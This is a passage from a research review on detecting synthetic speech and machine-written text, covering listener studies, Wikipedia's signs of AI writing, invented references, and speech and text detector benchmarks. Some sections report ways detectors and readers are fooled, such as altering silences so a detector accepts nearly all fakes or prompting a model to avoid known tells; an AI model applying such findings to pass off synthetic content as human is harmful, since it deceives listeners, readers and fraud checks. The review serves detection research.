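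None of these had a significant effect on its own. Without the label, listeners marked about 3 percentage points more of the synthetic speech, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 47 listeners, the study could have missed a modest effect. The listeners also knew they were supposed to look for artificial speech, so they had reason to ignore the label. Someone who sees the same label on a news site without being asked to look for artificial speech might rely on it much more.

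*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of distraction on 30 people in a laboratory. The researchers cloned the voices of four American and British newsreaders with an open-source system, TorToise, and edited out noise and other faults. Participants judged some clips without a second task. While judging others, they watched digits that changed every 0.8 seconds and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

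Accuracy was 68% without the second task and 66% with it, a difference well within chance. But the second task was easy, and 19 of the 30 participants found judging voices no harder with the digits than without them, including six who found it easier. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well someone would spot a synthetic voice while believing that a relative is in trouble and needs money at once.

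The same people then judged clips that accompanied news footage that did not show the newsreader. Their accuracy rose to 75%, although the pictures gave no clue about the voice. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus may help people concentrate. Each person judged only eight videos. The videos always came after the other tests, so practice may have contributed, but scores had risen only from 65% to 68% between the two earlier parts, and that increase could be due to chance.

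### What listeners say they notice

San Segundo and colleagues asked listeners to explain their judgments of the interview clips and reduced the answers to keywords. Spanish listeners mentioned intonation (130 times), pauses (66), speed (53), emotion (46), hesitation (34) and breathing (33). Japanese listeners most often mentioned inflection (61), intonation (44) and fluency (44), followed by general manner of speaking, tone, breathing, rhythm and pauses.

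None of the keywords refers to a misread number or abbreviation. Listeners had little chance to hear one, since the researchers had checked the transcripts and chosen the best recordings. Gohsen and colleagues' participants did often mention pronunciation, and took mispronounced words, mumbling and badly articulated word endings as signs of a fake.

Listeners who name a cue do not always use it successfully. Mai and colleagues found that listeners in both English and Mandarin named the same features when explaining right and wrong answers. For example, a listener might mention pauses and intonation whether they correctly accepted a real clip or wrongly rejected it. In Barrington and colleagues' two experiments, listeners mentioned background noise 79 times, but the amount of noise had no significant effect on their performance. In Gohsen and colleagues' study, some participants took a hoarse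 voice as a sign of a person and others took it as a sign of a machine. Some said that the words sounded AI-generated, although the real and cloned newsreaders spoke the same sentences.

These cues are unreliable because real people also pause awkwardly and speak without emotion, and good voice clones include breathing sounds and varied pitch.

Listeners in San Segundo and colleagues' test judged more accurately when their observations were more specific. Spanish listeners mentioned a regional accent in six verdicts, all of them correct. One pointed out that a celebrity who speaks Andalusian Spanish was speaking Castilian in the recording, a context error. Eleven of the 13 verdicts that mentioned particular consonants were also correct. The numbers are small, and the comments about consonants came from only five people. Many of the Spanish listeners had also studied linguistics.

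An accent error helps only a listener who knows how the person normally speaks. But in this test, knowing the celebrity's voice made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Gohsen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake in only 37% of cases. Lavan and colleagues expect close friends and partners to do better, but their experiments used only unfamiliar voices.

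### Does practice help?

Practice with feedback seems to help a little. In Müller and Choong's game, accuracy was 67.0% over players' first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Some of the difference may come from who kept playing, since only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50, and people who are good at a game are more likely to continue. They don't give separate figures for real and fake clips, so the players may have become better at hearing fakes, better at accepting real speech, or both.

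A listener can raise their hit rate simply by calling more clips fake. Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024), in *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, show how this can be mistaken for learning. They spent 15 to 20 minutes teaching students to listen for odd pitch, pauses, consonant bursts, breaths and sound quality. The students judged the same 20 clips a month before and a month after the lesson.

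The trained students became less likely to answer "unsure", but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Before the lesson, they had answered "unsure" 353 times. When they judged those clips again afterwards, they correctly identified 85% of the fakes but only about 20% of the real clips. If they called most of the other real clips fake, they were almost as likely to say "fake" about a real clip as about a fake one (a likelihood ratio of about 85 ÷ 80, or 1.06). Sun and colleagues describe this result as an improvement on uncertain items, but it was an improvement only because 16 of the 20 clips were fake, so "fake" was usually the right answer. Students who only read an article about deepfakes improved by 4 percentage points overall, mainly because they judged more of the real clips to be real.

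Mai and colleagues played five labelled fakes to half of their listeners before the test, which raised a score combining accuracy and confidence by about 4 points. They also calculated how often a listener's answers would rank a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. This figure rose from 73.8% to 75.5%. Greater suspicion alone would not raise this figure, because it would affect both clips equally, so the examples seem to have helped people distinguish the clips, but only very slightly. Without feedback, listeners did not improve during the test, and those who replayed clips more often did no better.

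Longer training with better clones was no more successful. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 Mandarin speakers listen for 12 minutes to stories labelled as human or AI. Afterwards, the listeners were barely better at telling human from AI speech in new sentences. However, their brains did respond differently to the two after the training, beginning about 55 milliseconds after the sound. Yang and colleagues hope that a more specialised course could teach people to use these differences. The listeners received no feedback on individual judgments, which may be one reason they learned so little.

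In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people's accuracy on one set of videos rose from 63.3% to 68.0% after they received corrective feedback. But they were judging pictures as well as sound, and they saw the same videos both times, so they may have remembered some of the answers.

A gain of about 4 points would not change much even if it were entirely real. For a listener who is equally accurate on real and fake clips, raising accuracy from 67% to 71% raises the likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict from about 2.0 to about 2.4. If one clip in 100 is fake, the trained listener's "fake" verdicts would still be wrong about 98% of the time.

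Combining many people's judgments helps far more than training one person. When Mai and colleagues averaged different listeners' answers to each clip, a fake scored as more suspicious than a real clip about 95% of the time. A newsroom could check an already public recording this way, but someone answering the phone has to decide alone.

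## Which slips give machine-written text away?

Unlike a listener on the phone, a reader can reread a doubtful sentence, search for a reference or compare the text with the author's earlier work. Leftover chatbot code in the text is very strong evidence that someone used a chatbot, while a word that chatbots favour is weak evidence on its own.

| Tell | Example | How a person could produce it | Strength when present |
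|---|---|---|---|
| Residue of the tool | The code "oaicite" where a footnote should be | By quoting it, or by pasting in a source that a chatbot found | Very strong evidence that someone used a chatbot, weaker evidence that it wrote the text |
| Error of fact or context | A reference to a paper that nobody wrote | By copying another author's bad reference | Strong if the details are provably false, weak if a search merely fails to find the paper |
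| Habit of style | "A testament to", or constant lists of three | By writing like a press release or a school essay | Weak one at a time |

This ranking is a matter of judgement, because few researchers have counted how often human writers produce the same features. It also applies only to text that contains one of them, since an author can delete leftover code in seconds.

### Residue of the tool

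Volunteers who clean up machine-written articles on Wikipedia list many such slips in an advice page, "Signs of AI writing". Because of a bug, ChatGPT sometimes writes "oaicite" or "contentReference" in place of a link to a source. Since February 2025, editors have also found codes such as "turn0search0". These appear as links in the chatbot's window but turn into code when a user pastes the answer into Wikipedia.

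Some leftover text is in plain English. An article about a mental health centre contained the words "As of my last knowledge update in January 2022". Someone complaining about an article forgot to replace "[Entertainer's Name]" with the name. A footnote about a song gave the web address as "PASTE_YOUTUBE_VIDEO_URL_HERE".

People also leave blanks unfilled, and Wikipedia has its own fill-in templates for new articles. Nobody types "oaicite" by accident, but a person may quote it, as the advice page does, or copy a passage that contains it.

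Even a genuine trace of a chatbot may reveal little about who wrote the text. For example, ChatGPT may add "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to the end of a web address. The advice page treats this as near-definitive proof that ChatGPT played some part, but some Wikipedia editors use a chatbot only to find a source for a sentence that they or someone else wrote earlier. Wikipedia's edit history usually shows whether this happened. Someone editing a manuscript has no such history unless the author supplies it.

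Formatting is weaker evidence. Chatbots mark bold text with asterisks, a convention called Markdown, while Wikipedia uses a different code. Programmers and Reddit users also write Markdown, so asterisks alone mean little. Markdown mixed with broken Wikipedia code is a much better sign, because few people would make both mistakes at once.

Wikipedia's policy for quickly deleting machine-written pages that nobody has reviewed relies on only the most objective signs. The other signs on the list are not enough by themselves to justify quick deletion.

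### Errors that people make too

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), an early study of mistakes in machine text, shows why an error count alone is poor evidence. The researchers trained online workers to mark problems in short news paragraphs without telling them whether a person or a language model had written each one. The workers marked more than 41,000 passages in about 1,300 paragraphs.

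The scheme, called Scarecrow, has ten categories. They include bad arithmetic ("£1,000 ($18,868)"), false facts ("Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau"), self-contradiction, repetition and breaches of common sense, such as a dress made at a spa. Two categories cover text that is hard to follow or check but not necessarily wrong.

Workers who marked errors in paragraphs by people and by language models found fewer factual and common-sense errors in the larger models' text. GPT-3, then the largest, did no better than smaller models in arithmetic or grammar. When it always chose the most probable next word, with a penalty for repeating words, its paragraphs had about as few errors as the human ones. Without the penalty, it did worse than GPT-2 XL, a much smaller predecessor. The number of visible errors therefore depended heavily on a setting that a reader can't know.

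Human paragraphs also received the most marks for technical jargon and for claims a reader would have to look up, so in that test a hard-to-check detail was, if anything, a sign of human writing. Contradictions are no more conclusive, because a human author can easily create one by revising one paragraph and forgetting another.

### Tortured phrases and wrong acronyms

The "tortured phrases" that Cabanac and colleagues described in 2021 are much clearer evidence of software use, because they come from rewording tools that break up technical terms. "Random forest", a statistical method, becomes "arbitrary backwoods", and "cloud computing" becomes "haze figuring". Authors use these tools to hide copied text from plagiarism checks.

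*From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), a paper on the pollution of research literature, rejects an author's poor English as the explanation for such phrases. Someone who has read the literature in their field has seen the usual term many times, as Cabanac and colleagues also point out, and would have little reason to invent another.

A few of the phrases can also appear in legitimate writing. "Enormous information", for example, is a tortured version of "big data" but could occur in an ordinary sentence. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* quotes so many tortured phrases that its author expects screening software to flag it. A person therefore checks each flagged paper before anyone treats it as suspect.

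The phrases can also lead investigators to evidence that doesn't depend on wording. When Cabanac and colleagues searched for 30 of them, they found the most matching articles in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Its median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days for the 2018 to 2020 volumes to 25 days in early 2021. The journal seemed to have stopped reviewing papers properly, whatever software their authors had used.

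A rewording tool can also change the words of a term but keep its acronym, so a paper might refer to "counterfeit consciousness (AI)". *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) cites work on these "tortured acronyms", including software that searches for them.

Another slip is expanding an acronym into a real term from the wrong field. Suppose a paper on language software expands ACL as "anterior cruciate ligament", a part of the knee, instead of the Association for Computational Linguistics. This is a context error, like reading "Quarry Dr." as "Quarry Doctor". A language model could make it, but so could a copy-editor who usually works on medical papers.

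### Invented references

Invented references are the best-measured textual sign of machine writing, and they have become much more common in published papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

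Even if people were responsible for every fabricated reference in 2023, that year's rate would account for only about a tenth of the affected papers in early 2026. Language models are the obvious explanation for the rest, but the audit could not rule out deliberate manipulation or paper mills (companies that sell fake papers). The rise also doesn't show that newer models invent more references than older ones, because many more authors now use language models.

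Invented references also appear in computer science papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Half of the papers came from the most recent meeting, EMNLP 2025. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at another conference, ACL 2026, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that verified invented references at SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

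The largest study estimates the number of invented references without identifying individual ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took 111 million references from three preprint archives and a collection of journal articles, and searched for each title in scholarly databases. Some searches failed long before chatbots existed, because of typing errors, badly extracted titles or works that no database lists. This failure rate was fairly steady until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used it as a baseline and counted only failures above that rate from then on.

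By August 2025 the excess was 1.91% of references on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences and law. It was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in the journal articles and 0.21% on bioRxiv, a biology archive. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

Invented references are far rarer in published papers than in chatbot output. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which language models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied, depending on the model and the task. Authors probably remove many of them, and some chatbots now search the web for sources. Zhao and colleagues also found that the invented references were spread thinly over many papers, so a typical affected bibliography is mostly sound, with one or two false entries, as one would expect if authors accept a chatbot's suggestions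 without checking them all.

Non-existent references are a tell that authors could easily remove, but many evidently don't, and checks after submission catch few of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals, where 85.3% of those references remained.

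An invented reference can also look more trustworthy than a real one. When the authors named in invented references matched real researchers, those researchers had on average 68.8% more publications than those listed on comparable genuine references. A reviewer who recognises an eminent name may not look up the paper.

### "Not found" and "false"

Failing to find a reference is much weaker evidence than finding provably false details in it. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference-checking programs on 104 references from three documents. 33 of the references had real problems, but some of these had wrong authors or identifiers rather than being invented.

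| Program | Problem references flagged | Sound references flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 2.2 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 2.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 1.9 |
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 1.9 |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 1.0 |

These ratios compare problem references with sound ones, not machine-written text with human-written text, so a flag is even weaker evidence of machine writing. HalRef's flags were useless in this small test, but it may have been at a disadvantage because its developer built it for papers in one conference's format. Many false flags occurred because programs misread the PDF or searched databases that did not list the work.

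A person can often check more than the software does. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing gives the example of a ChatGPT answer about Ohm's law that cites a 1967 article by C. L. Fortescue. The DOI, a permanent code that should lead to the article, leads to a different publication, and Fortescue had been dead for more than 30 years by then. Carelessness alone probably wouldn't lead an author to make all these mistakes, though they could have copied the finished reference from someone else's bibliography.

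A strange citation can be a human mistake. From 2018 to 2023, a design flaw in one of Wikipedia's editing tools led many editors to cite the wrong medical papers by accident. For example, a list of Disney television films cited a real article about rat livers.

### Habits of style

Some machine-written text contains no leftover code and no false facts, so a reader can judge it only by its style. Wikipedia's advice page includes among the signs phrases such as "stands as a testament", "pivotal moment" and "rich cultural heritage", as well as lists of three and excessive bold type. In one of its examples, an article gives the population of an Algerian town as 56,998, "creating a lively community within its borders".

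The page explains the habit statistically. A model tends to produce text that suits the widest range of subjects, so it replaces an unusual fact with general praise. For example, the inventor of a train-coupling device might be described as "a revolutionary titan of industry".

People write this way too, and the models learned it from them. Press releases are full of praise, and politicians often use lists of three. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* mentions sections that end with "In summary" or "Overall", which are common in school essays but rare in Wikipedia articles. A new contributor who has just left school may still end sections that way.

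Readers also disagree about what machine writing is like. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on articles they believed contained AI text, 6,046 of them with a stated reason. They also analysed 74 surveys of high school and university students in Vermont. Some students answered both before and after a workshop, so the surveys may come from as few as 44 people.

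The students' signs of AI writing included several pairs of opposites:

| Some students | Other students |
|---|---|
| "foolish and simple mistakes" | "lack of grammatical and syntactical errors" |
| "flowery language" | "bland" |
| "weirdly friendly" | "overly formal" |

One student described AI writing as both extremely formal in its grammar and full of grammatical errors. This comes close to treating both the absence and the presence of errors as signs of AI, a standard that any text would meet. More than 90% of the students still thought they could recognise AI writing at least sometimes.

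Students most consistently associated AI with neutrality and a lack of opinion or emotion, while Wikipedia's editors complained of a promotional or overenthusiastic tone. Morgenstern and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting. Friends expect each other to have feelings and opinions, but an encyclopedia should have neither, so each group noticed what was out of place.

Both groups could be right, since a chatbot may be evasive about a quarrel between friends and still gush about a small town. But a rule learned in one setting would then fail in the other. Human writers also use the wrong tone for a setting. A company's publicist, for example, will probably sound promotional when writing its Wikipedia article.

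The tags are also much less independent than their number suggests. Although 797 editors placed them, three of those editors placed about 70%. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that named any feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%. Editors increasingly just linked to a noticeboard where others had already reported the article. Many also worked from Wikipedia's list of signs, which some of the same editors help to write, so two editors may name the same sign because they both read the list.

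Morgenstern and colleagues did not test whether any of the judgements were correct, so their study shows what people treat as evidence but provides no hit rate or false alarm rate. Some people may not have been relying on evidence at all. When asked why a person in an invented chat had replied "this feels very chatgpt", several students thought the aim was to dismiss the other person's argument.

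### Readers who know the habits

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested whether readers could correctly identify machine-written articles. The researchers took 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines, all under 1,000 words, and had language models write 150 more with the same titles and subtitles. Readers judged the articles in five batches of 60, each half human-written. They explained each verdict but were not told which ones were wrong.

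The first reader to do very well turned out to edit chatbot text every day. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people who often used language models for writing, and all four also did well. Another four readers, who never used the models or used them only for other purposes, judged only the first batch.

| Readers | Articles | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
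| Four inexperienced readers, average | First 60 | 56.7% | 51.7% | 1.1 |
| Five frequent users, average | First 60 | 92.7% | 3.3% | 28 |
| Five frequent users, average | All 300 | 86.9% | 5.6% | 16 |
| Five frequent users, majority vote | All 300 | 99.3% | 0% | – |

The majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles. It raised no false alarms on the 150 human articles, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. Even at that rate, a majority verdict of "AI" would have a likelihood ratio of about 50, compared with around 2 in most of the listening tests with synthetic voices.

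Inexperienced readers failed largely because they relied on the wrong features. They took any unusual word as a sign of AI, although the models differed from human writers in how often they used particular words, such as "crucial" and "testament". Like the Vermont students, they attributed neutral writing to AI, so they mistook many ordinary news articles for machine-written ones. They also expected human writing to be more grammatical than AI writing, but in these articles the reverse was true. They were almost as confident as the frequent users, with average ratings of 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 respectively.

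Frequent chatbot users read a lot of text that they know a machine wrote, which probably trains them to recognize it. This exposure has taught them more than a short lesson taught listeners about synthetic voices. An article of several hundred words also contains many more clues than a single spoken sentence.

These readers succeeded mainly by noticing style, the weakest category of evidence when each tell is considered alone. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They also noticed subtler signs, such as every expert quoted in an article speaking in the same voice. One reader noticed the names; an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A human reporter may well interview someone called Sarah, so the name alone would prove little, but a dozen such details in one article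 are stronger evidence.

Their skill depended partly on which models they knew. One frequent user, who relied heavily on spotting words that models favour and had never used Claude, mistook 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch for machine-written text. Another identified at least 87% of the machine articles in each of the first three batches but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, because its contractions and slang seemed human. When Russell and colleagues told o1-Pro to avoid a list of the readers' own clues, this reader identified none. The majority vote still identified all 30 articles, because the five readers looked for different clues.

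The human articles were professionally edited, and each article was supposed to be entirely human or entirely machine-made. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a frequent user would wrongly accuse a student or someone writing in a second language. The models all date from 2024.

The share of an expert's tags that are mistakes depends on how many of the pages checked are machine-written. The accuracy of about 90% that Wikipedia's advice page gives for heavy users therefore doesn't support its conclusion that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pages are machine-written and that one reader with the frequent users' average rates checks them all. The reader would correctly tag about 43 pages and wrongly tag about 53, so more than half of the tags would be mistakes. If 500 of the pages were machine-written, only about 6% of the tags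 would be mistakes.

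## Do automatic detectors hold up on new models?

People can't closely check every student essay or every call to a bank, so checking at that scale requires software. Detectors do well on material that resembles their training data, but published speech detectors do much worse on newer systems and on recordings from real use, where some are no better than guessing. The newest language models are far better than older ones at recognising machine-written text, but they still sometimes label a person's writing as machine-written.

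### From a recording to a score

A typical speech detector works in five steps:

1. The software converts the recording to a standard form, usually 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, and often cuts or pads it to a fixed length, such as four seconds.
2. A large speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 turns the measurements into a series of numerical descriptions. WavLM, a similar model, produces one about every 20 milliseconds, or some 200 for a four-second clip.
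3. A smaller program, the classifier, combines the descriptions. Its developers have trained it on recordings labelled real or fake.
4. The classifier produces a single score.
5. The user's threshold turns the score into a verdict.

The large speech model learns from ordinary, unlabelled speech by identifying hidden moments of a recording from a set of possible descriptions, as in ProSDD's training. Cuccovillo and colleagues describe a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained this way on speech in 128 languages. They find that detectors built on it work better on unfamiliar recordings than older designs, which learn their sound filters from the labelled examples alone.

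None of these steps depends on a slip that a person would notice. The software doesn't transcribe the words, so it can't check whether the voice should have read 1984 as a year. Apart from prosody-based detectors, most use whatever separated the real recordings from the fakes in training, rather than features specified in advance.

### What speech detectors respond to

In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) studied three detectors that all use WavLM but have different classifiers. They calculated how far each moment of a recording pushed the score towards "fake" or "real". Three researchers then examined 100 recordings and described the most influential moments.

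The detectors were about equally accurate but relied on different evidence. To check this, Staněk and colleagues changed the internal representation of every silence to resemble silence in real speech, without changing the thresholds.

| Classifier | Strongest influences | Fakes accepted before | Fakes accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Very clean silences, sudden changes in background noise | 4.1% | 99.99% |
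| CA-MHFA | Short faults in speech sounds, especially "s" | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| SLS | Abrupt word endings, missing frequencies | 4.0% | 47.0% |

AASIST's equal error rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. The detector still rated most fakes as more suspicious than most real recordings, but all the scores had shifted, so the old threshold classified almost every fake as real. Zhou and Wang found the same weakness when they tested a detector outside the laboratory.

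A listener could also notice a few of the cues that influenced the detectors. All three often treated a natural breath as evidence of a real speaker and a distorted one as evidence of a fake, so fakes with convincing breaths could fool them.

Cuccovillo and colleagues think most detectors respond mainly to traces of the vocoder, the part of a speech system that produces the final waveform. Neural codecs, which use similar networks to compress audio, leave such traces in genuine speech too. The researchers passed genuine recordings through several of these codecs. With all but one, recent detectors became much worse at distinguishing the recordings from fakes. If phone and messaging services adopt neural codecs, real callers' speech will contain the traces that detectors now treat as signs of synthetic speech.

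### Competition results and real recordings

The best laboratory results come from ASVspoof 5, a public competition. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe a test set of 138,688 real recordings and 542,086 fakes made with 16 kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. Contributors had tuned their speech systems against other detectors, and some fakes also contained changes designed to defeat detection.

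Two well-known older detectors had equal error rates of 29.1% and 36.0%. The best team that used only the supplied training data reached 8.6%, and the best team that could also use outside data and large speech models reached 2.6%.

That winning entry would have accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers set in advance. They had assumed that 5% of recordings were fake and that accepting a fake was ten times as costly as rejecting real speech. If a score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of real speech, the best threshold under these assumptions is

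τ = −ln[(1 ÷ 10) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05)] = −ln 1.9 ≈ −0.64

Several leading teams had scaled their scores to run from 0 to 1, so every recording scored above the −0.64 threshold and passed as real. The organisers encouraged but did not require teams to submit likelihood ratios. A team could correct the scale with suitable labelled recordings, and a bank would have to do the same with recordings like its own calls.

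*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), a later evaluation of 53 teams' entries, found that many did well, but that neural compression and attacks aimed at detectors made them perform worse.

Recordings from real use are harder for detectors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) introduced a collection of deepfakes that people circulated in 2024. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), the deepfakes came from social media, detection websites and public submissions, and include 56.5 hours of audio. The collection as a whole covers 52 languages.

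*Deepfake-Eval-2024* scores detectors by AUC, the probability that a random fake gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5. Open-source audio detectors had an AUC 48% lower on average than on the academic datasets their developers had used for testing. A drop of that size would take a nearly perfect detector down to about 0.5. No open-source detector for audio, video or images scored above 0.58. These were off-the-shelf models, so the result doesn't apply to commercial products or to detectors retrained on similar recordings.

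*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight published detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems. Seven were text-to-speech systems, including CosyVoice 3 and Qwen3-TTS, and three did voice conversion. On unprocessed fakes, the best detector had an equal error rate of 26.7%, and the others ranged from 39.9% to 54.4%. Above 50%, a detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech.

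The table compares the best results. The equal error rate in the Deepfake-Eval-2024 row is calculated from an AUC of 0.58, using the standard statistical model of detector scores.

| Recordings | Best detector | Equal error rate | Likelihood ratio of "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | Winning entry with outside data | 2.6% | 38 |
| ASVspoof 5 | SLS, trained on the competition's data | 4.0% | 24 |
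| Ten recent systems, Sharma and Wang | Best of eight published detectors | 26.7% | 2.7 |
| Real use, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | Best open-source detector | about 44% | 1.3 |

A verdict of "fake" is strong evidence in the first two rows, but in the last two it is only about as strong as an ordinary listener's opinion. Newer speech systems explain only part of this difference, because the collections also differ in speakers, languages and recording conditions. For example, the detector in Müller and Choong's listening game did far better, perhaps because its training data resembled the game's clips.

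Good training data doesn't guarantee success either. Two of Sharma and Wang's eight detectors were trained on ASVspoof 5. One performed best overall, and the other did no better than guessing, with an equal error rate of 52.6%.

The hardest system in the test was Seed-VC, a voice converter on which no detector had an equal error rate below 41%. The published detectors were therefore little help against voice conversion, which listening for misread numbers doesn't expose either.

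### Telephone audio

Phone networks compress speech heavily, and detectors often mistake the effects of compression for signs of synthesis. Staněk and colleagues tested three detectors, and most of the errors that all three made with high confidence involved strong compression. The detectors gave genuine speech scores that strongly suggested synthesis when it had passed through AMR, a codec for mobile calls, or Opus, which is common in internet calls.

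In another test, Staněk and colleagues reduced the difference between loud and quiet sounds. With their thresholds unchanged, the detectors called 8.4–11.9% of genuine recordings fake, up from 4.0–5.3%. The rate for one detector, SLS, rose from 4.0% to 9.8%, though it still caught about 96% of the fakes.

Suppose SLS had these last two rates at a bank where one call in a thousand was fake. In 100,000 calls, it would catch 96 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 9,800 genuine calls, so only about 1% of its alerts would be correct. Combining the three detectors lowered the best equal error rate only from 3.98% to 3.77%, even though they rely on different evidence. Staněk and colleagues suspect the gain was small because compression misleads all three.

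Sharma and Wang imitated the narrow frequency range of a phone line. The best detector's equal error rate rose slightly, from 26.7% to 29.5%, and some of the others improved. However, Sharma and Wang describe processing only the fake recordings, so these figures don't measure how often a detector would reject a genuine caller on a phone line. Adding loud white noise even lowered the best detector's error rate, from 26.7% to 17.4%, perhaps because only the fakes were noisy.

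Neither study used actual phone calls, with their varied handsets, background sounds and dropouts. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* also points out that most detectors assume the whole recording is available, whereas a bank clerk on a live call needs a warning before the money leaves the account.

### Two ways to score a text

Some text detectors measure how predictable the words are. A language model reads the text from the beginning and calculates the probability of each word given the words before it. Since language models write by choosing likely words, their own text tends to be more predictable than a person's. A common measure is *perplexity*. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

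perplexity = [1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)]^(1/n)

If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. If the writer replaces the last word with a surprising one that has a probability of 0.002, the perplexity rises to 10. A simple detector calls a text machine-written when its perplexity falls below a threshold. (Real systems use word fragments as well as whole words.)

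Other detectors learn from texts labelled human or machine. Many are language models further trained on such examples. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, built a simpler kind that is easier to inspect. Their software calculates 30 features of a text, such as the number of paragraphs, the variety of sentence lengths and the share of pronouns. A classifier then uses these features to estimate the probability that a machine wrote the text.

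Neither approach relies on the errors by which a careful reader recognizes machine-generated text. A predictability detector may not flag a plausible invented reference, and counting paragraphs or pronouns certainly won't expose it. Pudasaini and colleagues did consider the number of grammatical mistakes as a feature, but the human texts contained more of them.

Predictability also varies with the model that wrote the text. Geng and Poibeau cite a test of Binoculars, a well-known detector of this type. Its AUC was at least 0.88 on text from several models but only 0.55, close to chance, on text from Claude.

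### High scores on familiar datasets

Pudasaini and colleagues asked whether trained detectors learn the traits of machine writing in general or only those of a particular dataset. They trained four classifiers on each of two public datasets, PAN and COLING. Their best PAN detector would have come second in that dataset's 2025 competition.

They report F1 scores, which combine missed machine texts and false alarms in one number:

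F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Here a hit is a machine-written text that the detector correctly identifies. The last row of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the approximate score of a program that labels every text machine-written.

| Trained on | F1 on PAN | F1 on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | 95.5–97.3 | 67.2–76.6 |
| COLING | 78.1–82.8 | 75.5–80.3 |
| Nothing: every text is "machine" | 78 | 77 |

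The detectors trained on PAN did worse on COLING than a program that does no detection. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on COLING may generalise better, since they score about as well on PAN as on COLING. But most of their scores are only slightly above those of the program that does no detection, so they had little detection ability to lose when tested on PAN.

F1 can be misleading. The best COLING detector had an F1 score of about 80 and caught 6,141 of 6,280 machine-written texts, a hit rate of 98%. But it also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, a false alarm rate of 74%. Its "machine" verdicts therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

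The features explain many of these mistakes. The most important one in the COLING detector was the number of paragraphs. The human texts it correctly accepted had a median of 17 paragraphs, while both the machine-written texts it caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged had a median of one. A human text with a single paragraph therefore resembled a machine-written one. The next most important feature was how far a standard program could compress the text, which depends partly on the text's length and subject. In the PAN detector, the variety of parts of speech mattered most. Much of PAN's human writing is fiction or comes from people asked to disguise their style, so a detector could do well by recognising those kinds of text.

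Pudasaini and colleagues also tried the best detector from each dataset on text from models released after the datasets were compiled:

| Model that wrote the text | Missed by the PAN detector | Missed by the COLING detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4% | 18.4% |

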